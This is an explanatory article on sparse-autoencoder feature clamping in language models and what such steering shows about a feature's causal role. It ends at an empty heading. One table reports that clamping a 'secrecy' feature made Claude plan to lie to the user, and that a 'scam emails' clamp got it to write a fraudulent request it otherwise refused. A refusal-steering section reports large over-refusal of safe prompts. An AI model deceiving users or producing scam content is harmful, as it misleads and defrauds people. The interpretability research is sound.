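# What steering by feature clamping does and does not show about causal role

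## How a feature is clamped, and four claims the result may be used to support

Feature clamping is an experimental technique in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher holds one of a network's internal quantities, called a feature, at a chosen value while the network runs, then compares the output with what the network produces without the clamp. The effect on a language model can be large. For example, if a feature normally responds to text about a landmark, clamping it at a high enough value may make the model mention the landmark whatever the question.

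A clamping experiment directly shows only how the model behaves while the feature is clamped. Researchers often also take the result as evidence about the unedited model. If the clamped model behaves as the feature's label predicts, they conclude that the feature presumably plays the same role all the time. This is sometimes right, but whether we can conclude anything about the unedited model depends on how the clamping works and on which of several claims the researcher wants to support.

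### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because a change at one layer carries through to all later layers.

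The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that concepts correspond instead to directions in the space of possible vectors, and that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find the directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature $i$ from the residual vector $x$:

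$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature contributes when active. Training penalises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total size of the activations, so the SAE tends to reconstruct each vector from only a few active features. Some papers call the features latents.

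*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. People usually label a feature by what its encoder detects, looking at the texts on which the feature is most active and writing down what they have in common. A clamp acts through the decoder, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that the decoder generates what the encoder detects.

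The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, accounted for the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an unexplained fraction that ranges from 0.06 at the first layer to 0.53 at layer 22. Explained variance can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations when a single direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance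 outside the dominant direction.

### The clamp

An experimenter who simply swapped $x$ for its reconstruction would therefore damage the model before touching any feature. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by keeping the error. They write the residual vector as $x = \hat{x} + e$ and change one feature's activation from $a$ to a chosen value $a^*$. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum, it shifts by $(a^* - a)d$, where $d$ is that feature's decoder direction. Then they add the error back:

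$$x' = \hat{x} + (a^* - a)d + e = x + (a^* - a)d$$

The other features, the bias and the error do not appear in the formula. The clamp uses only the feature's direction $d$ and its current activation $a$ from the SAE, and the difference between $a$ and the target $a^*$ sets how far to push. If $a^*$ equals $a$, the formula returns the original vector exactly, however poorly the SAE reconstructs it. A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, where $a$ is zero and the clamp adds the fixed vector $a^*d$. Templeton and colleagues apply the edit at every token position and let the later layers run as usual.

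As an invented example, suppose a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to a residual vector of length 100, and the feature never exceeds 10 on ordinary text. Clamping the feature from 0 to its natural maximum adds a vector of length 10, which increases the total length only to $\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2}$, or about 100.5. Clamping it to ten times its maximum adds a vector as long as the original, which increases the total length to about 141.

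The second edit raises one feature but also weakens everything else in the residual vector, because most current language models rescale that vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. Rescaling the edited vector to a length of 100 shrinks the original content to a length of about 71, a reduction of nearly 30%.

A feature "clamped to $a^*$" may not read as $a^*$ if the experimenter feeds the edited vector back through the encoder, because the encoder's weights $w$ and the decoder direction $d$ are different vectors. Before the ReLU, the reading changes by $w \cdot d$ times the amount written along $d$. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports a factor of about 0.28 for one feature in Gemma 2 2B. Writing 400 units along its decoder direction raised the reading by only about 113, so reaching a target reading required writing about 3.5 times the difference between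 the target and the original reading. Neither the amount written nor the change in the reading is the "true" strength of the push, since later layers read the residual stream and never receive the encoder's output, but a paper that reports one of them should make clear which it is.

### High clamps, zeros, added vectors and copied values

The formula leaves $a^*$ open, and different kinds of experiment fill it in differently.

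Clamping high means setting a feature to a value well above what ordinary text produces. Templeton and colleagues state their clamps as multiples of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data, so 5× is five times that maximum. They also use negative multiples, which the encoder could never output. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 for each feature and chose among them by how highly GPT-4o rated the resulting text. That is sensible if the aim is to steer the model, meaning to change its behaviour by altering its activations, but the strength that works best may have little to do with the values the feature takes without clamping.

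Clamping to zero is a form of ablation, the removal of a component's contribution. The formula becomes $x' = x - ad$, so the edit changes nothing on tokens where the feature was already inactive. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies this to whole sets of features, subtracting their decoder contributions from the original residual vector to preserve the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer replacing a component with its average value, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Zero does have a meaning for an SAE feature, since it is the feature's value when inactive. Still, zeroing a feature may leave much of the activation along $d$ in place, because other features and the error term can also point partly in that direction. Directional ablation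 is a more drastic edit that removes everything along a direction.

Adding a steering vector does not require an SAE. The experimenter adds $\lambda v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This adds the same vector at every token, whereas a clamp changes the residual stream less where the feature is already active. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use a hybrid that adds a multiple of the prompt's strongest feature activation to the target feature's existing value. In the formula they give, the decoder's output then replaces the residual vector, so the reconstruction error is also lost.

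The last option is to copy the value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general technique, activation patching, with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, saves some activations, and writes them into a run on the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about which landmark the prompt names, and not only information the prompts share, such as that they are in English. When the experimenter copies a single feature, $a^*$ is a value the model produced on a real input, so it stays within the feature's natural range, the values the feature takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

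Clamping a feature to a value in its natural range can still produce an unnatural activation vector. The activation manifold is the region of activation space that ordinary inputs produce, and a feature value that is common in one context may put the vector outside that region in another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, approximate the manifold for simple tasks by fitting a smooth curve through averaged activations from unedited runs. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use a stricter standard and prove, under assumptions they consider practical, that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. Exact matching doesn't distinguish small edits from large ones, so measuring how far the edit moved the vector off the manifold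 is more useful for judging an experiment.

### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li separate four claims a researcher might make about a feature, and for each they ask for somewhat more evidence than usual.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence Che and Li ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's activation tracks a concept | The separation recurs on fresh inputs, with the feature's site and the labels fixed |
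| Control | Editing the feature changes a behaviour, at whatever strength | The predicted effect appears at a value the researchers have checked and compared with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value reproduces the behaviour in an input that lacks it | The share of the natural difference that appears when they copy the value in |
| Use | The model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature | The share that disappears when they copy the value out, or the share of an earlier disturbance that restoring the feature reverses, whichever is larger |

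The last two claims come in degrees, and the only evidence for them is values seen on natural inputs. The example of an alarm clock shows why a researcher can't infer one claim from the one before it.

Suppose somebody is awake by ten past seven on weekdays and sleeps late on Sundays, and we want to know which things in the house explain the difference. A calendar by the bed always shows the correct day, which perfectly predicts whether they wake early or sleep late. But turning its page to "Tuesday" on a Sunday morning doesn't wake them, so the calendar is associated with their waking without controlling it.

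In Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found an early-layer feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strengths had no recognisable effect on the model's writing, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". Steering with a later-layer feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, even though the feature scored zero for responding to the words it promotes. Of the 100 features they sampled from each layer, few scored high for both detecting a word and producing it. So a feature can have control without association, as well as the reverse. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found an extreme version in small artificial models, where some SAE units never fired for the feature they matched but steered it strongly.

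Suppose a coffee machine in the house starts at seven on weekdays, two closed doors away from the sleeper. Running it at its normal volume on a Sunday doesn't wake the sleeper, but playing a recording of it through a concert loudspeaker beside the bed does. The experimenter can now wake the sleeper with a sound that really does occur at the right time every weekday, but would be wrong to conclude that the coffee machine is what wakes this person on those days. This is control without sufficiency, and a clamp at ten times the feature's natural maximum can't rule it out. The loudspeaker works because sleepers are sensitive to loud noise in general. Similarly, a large enough push along a feature's direction may activate later parts of a model that the feature's ordinary values never affect.

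A sleeper has two alarm clocks, a main one set for seven and a backup set for five past. If the backup rings at its ordinary volume on a Sunday, when neither alarm is normally set, it wakes the sleeper, so it is sufficient. On a Tuesday the sleeper is already up when the backup rings, so the usual waking doesn't depend on it and silencing it changes nothing.

A feature can also be used without being sufficient to produce the behavior. Suppose a house has one alarm clock and the sleeper wears earplugs on Saturday nights. Ringing the clock on Sunday does nothing, but stopping it on Tuesday makes the person late for work. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. If an output needs both A *and* B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only A *or* B, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one does no harm.

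In the "or" case, a removal test can miss a feature that the model uses. If both clocks are set for seven, silencing either one has no effect, but it would be odd to conclude that neither wakes the sleeper. Che and Li therefore don't rely on removal alone. They also disturb the model at an earlier point, restore the feature to its natural value, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

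## What clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet showed

The best-known clamping experiment dates from May 2024. In the largest of their three SAEs, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

The feature's label was chosen before the clamping, based only on inputs. The feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (text unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong activations scored high. The feature also responded to pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text, and to the first sentence of the bridge's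 Wikipedia article in several languages.

The researchers clamped other features too, and the effects again tended to match the labels.

| Feature's label | Clamp, as a multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
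| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without its bug |
| Addition | 5 | Treated a function that multiplies as one that adds |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for money, which it otherwise refused to do |
| AI assistant | −2 | Called itself a person |

The addition result is perhaps the most convincing. The feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function adds only by calling another function that adds. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its two arguments and asked for its output on 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2, but when they clamped the feature it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

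### The case for believing the label

It's hard to see how a general disturbance could produce that answer. A random change to the model's activations might make it worse at arithmetic, but it would be a strange coincidence if the model then gave the correct answer to a different sum and a matching explanation. Similarly, a disturbed model could say many things about itself, but this one named the landmark that the researchers had already used to label the feature.

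The SAE's training didn't force this match, because it doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write. Templeton and colleagues also intervened in contexts where the features were inactive, so they weren't just strengthening something the prompt had already started. They call the results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

The code-error feature adds a different kind of support because the researchers could change it in both directions. It is active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Raising it made the model report an error that wasn't there, and setting it far below zero made the model miss a real one. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of input, the model rewrote the function without the typo, though this last effect depended on the details of the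 prompt.

These results are good evidence that later layers use the Golden Gate Bridge direction as a representation of the bridge, at least when the feature is clamped to a high value. They show more than that clamping can change the output, since the kind of change was predictable from the feature's label. They don't establish whether Claude relies on this feature when it discusses the bridge normally.

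### Values the model never reached by itself

Templeton and colleagues remark in an appendix that they usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum, and the strength needed varied by feature. At about 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat the same token indefinitely.

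"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that clamping may require large values because features with related meanings normally fire together, while a clamp changes only one. A passage about the bridge might also activate features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing. The bridge feature at its natural maximum would then supply only part of the usual signal, and clamping it at ten times that maximum would make up for the missing features.

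This may well be right, but it changes what the experiment supports. If clamping one feature substitutes for activating a whole group, then the label describes something the group does, and the one feature's share could be small. A clamp this large might also set off later computations that ordinary text about the bridge never does. Clamping the whole group at natural values would help to decide between these explanations. If the other features are what's missing, the model should start talking about the bridge, whereas the second explanation gives no reason to expect that.

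The bridge feature's high activation on text about the bridge is also weak evidence that the model's next word depends on the feature. For two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how active each feature was with how much removing it changed the output, and found a correlation of only about 0.12.

The researchers also note that they could be misled more generally if a feature's effects differ from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of this in 2024, but later work has found some.

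### One feature at one strength is one cell of a grid

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that the usual way of checking a feature's label, which is to steer one feature at one typical strength and look at the text, samples too little. The paper proposes a grid. Its columns are positive and negative strengths, and its rows are a single feature, several features steered together, and random directions that disturb the model by the same amount.

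They built the grid around a quirk of small chat models. About 82% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, used words like "consciousness" and "existence", compared with 0.3% of its answers to practical requests such as recipes. They looked for SAE features that were more active in the philosophical answers, then steered by scaling a feature's decoder direction to length 1, multiplying it by $c$, and adding the result at every token. The residual vectors had an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts, and $c$ ran from −1000 to 1000, so the largest added vectors were nearly two-thirds as long as the average residual vector.

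#### A disclaimer feature that produces something else

One feature was most active when the model was explaining that, as an AI, it had no personal thoughts or emotions, so the natural label is "AI self-disclaimer". On eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 samples each, 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature reduced that rate to 34.4% at $c = 500$ and to zero at $c = 1000$, although a feature that simply produces disclaimers should have kept the rate at least as high. Lowering the feature also reduced the rate, to 3.1% at $c = -1000$.

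At $c = 500$, the model stopped giving disclaimers and spoke like a contemplative philosopher. When asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Nothing in the feature's label suggested that clamping it would have this effect.

However, much of that text was poor. At $c = 500$, a standard check for repeated words and very short answers found no breakdown, but the answers' vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual. A stricter check that also counts repeated phrases found only 12 of the 96 answers intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering results that rely on the standard check may therefore include broken text among the successes.

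A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text. At $c = -200$, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, while the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Almost 90% of the answers at this setting were intact. This is better evidence that one direction can produce two fluent styles, but it conflicts less with the feature's label, because pushing a disclaimer feature down made disclaimers rarer, as expected, and only the switch to "we" was surprising.

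Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also show that a rise and fall across strengths doesn't by itself reveal a second role. Another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", seemed to stop producing philosophical words at $c = 1000$, but 89% of the answers at that strength were word loops or nonsense. A third feature, for humans making art, behaved much as a simple label would suggest. The share of answers containing philosophical words rose from 0% at the lowest strength to 99% at $c = 500$.

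They then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one candidate, which they rejected on inspection. But the rule could not have detected the disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text was already degrading at the steering strengths that changed its style. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how common these switches are.

#### Three features pushed down together

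For the second row of the grid, the researchers used the disclaimer feature, a feature for philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. Pushing any one of them down to $c = -500$ left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were pushed down to that strength together, the text kept the layout of a recipe, but meaningless codes replaced some of the content. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers.

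They tried five other sets of three features, chosen to be active on practical text and to give a push of the same size. None of the 360 answers contained the codes. By the standard check, these sets broke the text more often than the original three, but they did other kinds of damage, so the original three were special in the kind of damage they did.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can still write with real content when any one of the three features is removed, but not when all three are. The first part of this conclusion is a fair warning, since the remaining features may compensate for the missing one.

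The second half is doubtful because these features were selected for being *less* active on recipes than on philosophical answers. They may be inactive on the soup recipe, in which case subtracting 500 units along each direction pushes them far below zero rather than removing a contribution they were making. Showing that recipes depend on the three features would require setting them to zero, or to the values they take on other inputs, and finding that the recipe gets worse.

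Part of the joint effect also comes from the size of the combined push, since three nearly perpendicular pushes of 500 add up to one of about 955. The fair comparison is therefore with a single feature at −1000, which produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for joint suppression. The joint rate is much higher, but with so few cases the uncertainty ranges still overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint suppression broke 20.8% of practical answers and a single feature at matched size broke 12.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

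#### Random directions of the same size

The last row shows a test of whether any push this large would have the same effect. The researchers drew 50 random directions and steered Qwen along each at $c = -1000$. On average, this lengthened the residual vector by a bit over half and turned it by about 50 degrees, much as the three features did together. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers (0.25%), compared with 9.7% for the three features. In a pilot with five of the directions, 31 of 40 recipes still had their structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil.

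The result was the same in the other two models. In Gemma, joint steering broke 58% of practical answers, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama, random directions broke none of 120 answers when the researchers steered in the negative direction. So the direction of steering matters as well as its size. Random steering still does harm, and in Qwen it reduced the usual variety of vocabulary by about a third.

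Steering with a matched random direction as a control would add little to the Golden Gate Bridge result, because a random vector is unlikely to make a model claim to be a particular bridge. The control matters far more for outcomes that many kinds of damage could cause, such as garbled text, wrong answers or a change in how often a model refuses. Without it, those steering results are hard to interpret.

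### Does a good label predict a good effect?

The grid covers a handful of features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied thousands and removed them instead of amplifying them. In Gemma 2 2B, they set one active feature at a time to zero, using up to 64 contexts for each feature, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. They then checked whether these changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

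They compared *content* features, which carry information such as which country a city is in, with *function* features, which perform operations such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase. Of roughly 10,600 content features with enough data, only 25 had effects that lined up along a single direction, although one might expect a feature for France to favour "France" wherever it appears. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, showed some looser pattern, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 function features, 3 had a single direction and nearly all the rest showed no clear pattern.

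This result is less of a problem for function features than it sounds. A feature that helps the model copy should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on the output will vary from prompt to prompt even if "copying" is exactly the right label. These features do affect performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together, accuracy on a task of matching words to labels fell from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94% on average. A description of what a feature does can therefore be right even if we can't use it to predict which words a clamp will promote.

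Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked more broadly whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They scored steering by having a judge rate whether the steered text was fluent, followed the instructions and contained the intended concept.

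The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with many active features per token.

These comparisons are between whole SAEs, each scored on a sample of 100 features, so they don't directly show whether a well-labelled *feature* steers better than a badly labelled one. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, which more than doubled the average steering score in each model. How much an SAE gained from this selection was almost unrelated to its interpretability (−0.07). This is a narrower result than finding that interpretability and steering are unrelated among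 the best features, though Wang and colleagues sometimes describe it that way.

### What else a clamp changes

Clamping a feature can also produce the effect its label describes along with substantial other effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They took the features that were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, amplified them, and kept the one that raised refusals most reliably. The clamp values below are raw activations, not multiples of a maximum. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

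| Clamp value | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Unsurprisingly, a model pushed to refuse will also refuse some harmless requests. The losses on the two tests are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a test question. It answered wrongly more often, and on MMLU it became much more likely to pick option C. A milder clamp on a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B cut MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

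They then amplified a feature in Phi-3 Mini that makes it talk about Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, so a special link between safety and ability can't explain the losses. Perhaps any change of this size would have done similar harm, or perhaps these directions carry other information that the model needs. The steering-grid study suggests that both could play a part, since random directions also did damage there, but less than feature directions did.

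These losses are a reason to measure more than the expected behaviour when studying what a feature does. A researcher who counted only refusals would have seen a refusal feature working as labelled. The test scores show that the clamp also disrupts computations with no obvious connection to refusing, and that disruption might cause some of the extra refusals.

### The dispute over AxBench

In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. A model that responds to a request for a soup recipe by saying it is a bridge would therefore score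 zero for not following the instruction, however well it expressed the concept.

In the paper, asking the model to include the concept worked much better than clamping an SAE feature, and so did several other simple methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that the benchmark had used poorly chosen labels. They made new ones from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their questions. A feature was labeled "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

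With these changes, clamping performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for the task, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, because the model's developers trained it to follow prompts. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less attractive for real products.

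Their check on the filters matters more here than the ranking. The filters included a measure of each feature's effect on the output, and leaving it out made little difference. Features chosen only for what they *detect* still made the model write about those things. This is evidence that a careful label can predict the effect of a clamp. It needn't conflict with the weak correlation Wang and colleagues found, because the best 50 matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features can have the effects their labels predict even if labels in general are poor guides.

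When steering strengths are chosen to maximize the judge's score, the score shows only what a direction can make the model write. Successful steering therefore doesn't confirm a feature's "ground truth" label, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it does.

LoRA steers well, but that is not evidence that the original model computes anything with the added weights, since it didn't have them. Prompting steers better still, without identifying any feature. Even if SAE features had steered better than both, we would not know whether their natural values are enough to produce the behaviour or whether the unedited model depends on them.

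A poor score on AxBench also wouldn't show that a model doesn't use a feature. The nine features that Hoang and colleagues removed would probably score poorly, because they have no fixed concept to add to a text, but the model got most of its answers wrong without them.

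## An entity-recognition feature that steers strongly but does little at natural values

Researchers have compared the effects of pushing two features in Gemma 2 2B far beyond their natural range, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, with the effects of setting them to values they reach on ordinary questions. One feature is mostly active on names the model has information about, and the other on names it has no information about.

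Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found the pair while studying hallucination. A model asked about an obscure song may reply that it has no information or invent an answer. They wanted to know whether the model first checks if it recognises the name, and whether that check affects which response it gives.

### Choosing features that separate known from unknown names

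The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped entities that fell in between.

They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. Each feature $j$ received a score for unknown names:

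$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of unknown or known entities on which the feature is active, so a feature active on every unknown name and no known one would score 1. The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four, which rules out a feature that only picks up obscure songs. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in general text. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction.

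The winning unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-name feature is active on the real names. On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active 53% of the time and the known-name feature 6%. In general text, the unknown-name feature's activation had no correlation with how predictable the token was, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it responds to any surprising word.

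### A push twice as long as the residual vector

To test whether the unknown-name feature could control the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model then declined to answer almost every time.

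Steering with the known-name feature had a weaker effect, making the model decline slightly less often. In one example, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent feature didn't reduce refusals. The weaker effect may depend on the model and the method, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the Polish model Bielik suppresses this kind of refusal as easily as it induces it.

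The multiple was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual vector. If the two are at right angles, rescaling shrinks the original content to about 45% of its usual size. The model might decline to answer simply because it has lost information about the name.

Sample answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player the model doesn't know, show how the effect varies with steering strength. With no steering, the model said he was born in Berlin, and at a strength of 100 it still said Germany. It first declined to answer at 200. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 upwards most answers began with stray characters.

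Ferrando and colleagues also ran a removal test, editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. The model then declined to answer far less often. Unlike the steering result, this is evidence that the model uses the direction. However, the edit amounts to directional ablation at every layer and token, so it shows only that the model uses something along this direction, which may include more than the feature.

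### The same feature at a natural value

Che and Li re-tested both features in October 2026, starting with the original findings. On 800 held-out entities, the known-name feature scored 0.874 at separating known from unknown names, and the unknown-name feature scored 0.745. The score is the chance that a feature ranks a random known name and a random unknown name in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The unknown-name feature ranks about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

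The steering also replicated. Che and Li set the steering to 400, the lower end of the published range, and asked 400 questions about unknown entities. The share of responses in which the model abstained (gave no real answer) rose from 33% to 79%. They classified the responses with a language model that they had checked against human labels. The original study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would have put the steered figure at 92%. The two methods agree almost exactly on unsteered text, so phrase matching seems to be unreliable mainly when the model is steered.

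They then asked 400 new questions about unknown entities and fixed the value of the unknown-name feature only at the last token of each name. They tested two values, one near the 95th percentile of the feature's unedited values and one equal to the value that the published steering reaches.

| Setting | Feature's value | Share abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 37.0% |
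| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural target raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Eighteen questions switched from an answer to an abstention and twelve switched the other way, roughly the split expected if the edit did nothing. The high target raised abstention by 12 points, but that target was almost four times the largest value the feature took on any of the 400 unedited questions.

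Clamping to the natural target moved the feature by more than 10 units on a typical question. In a separate set of matched questions, the feature averaged less than half that much higher on unknown names than on known ones (4.6 units), and the model abstained 28 points more often on the unknown names. If the feature were responsible for much of that 28-point difference, a move of more than 10 units should have clearly changed how often the model abstained, unless the feature had already had its full effect on these unknown names and increasing it further added nothing.

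Che and Li checked this by copying the feature's values between matched known and unknown names. Giving a known name its unknown partner's value reproduced only about 12% of the natural difference, again with an interval that includes zero. The upper end of that interval is 34%, so the feature might still contribute moderately, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Two names for the same game

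A different test of the known-name feature used things that have both a common name and a rare one. For example, "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" have the same correct answer, but the model is more likely to give it when the question uses the common name. The known-name feature is also more active on common names, so it may be what helps the model answer correctly.

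Che and Li ran 500 such pairs. Their baseline was the question with the rare name.

| Change to the question or the model | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 | 7.6 to 14.8 |
| Copy in the whole residual vector from the common name | +10.6 | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy in only the known-name feature's value | −0.2 | −2.0 to 1.6 |

Copying the whole vector at the name's last token recovers nearly all of the benefit, so the useful information is present at that layer and token, and an edit there can supply it. The known-name feature accounts for none of that benefit.

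This is strong evidence that the feature's ordinary values don't help the model recall facts, but weaker evidence about abstention. The whole vector also specifies *which* game the question is about, and if the model can't identify BFP4F, a signal that the name is familiar won't supply its genre. A feature could therefore fail this test completely and still influence whether the model attempts an answer.

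### A direction that does work at a natural value

A null result at natural values might only mean that changing one direction at one token by a natural amount is never enough to change a model's behaviour. Che and Li therefore needed an example in which such an edit changes the behaviour.

They used a refusal direction, adapting a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction to answer or refuse, and fitted a direction to the difference in the model's activations. On 100 new prompts, they set the activation along this direction to its average on the "refuse" prompts, editing only layer 15 at the last token of the prompt. Refusals rose by 29 points, with an interval from 18 to 39.

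So natural-value edits at a single token can have large effects, and the method can detect them. But the refusal edit isn't a perfect comparison, because it acts at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, whereas the familiarity edit acts on the name. The refusal direction also comes from directly comparing the two behaviours, so it is more likely than a single SAE feature to capture everything relevant.

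### Why the strong push works

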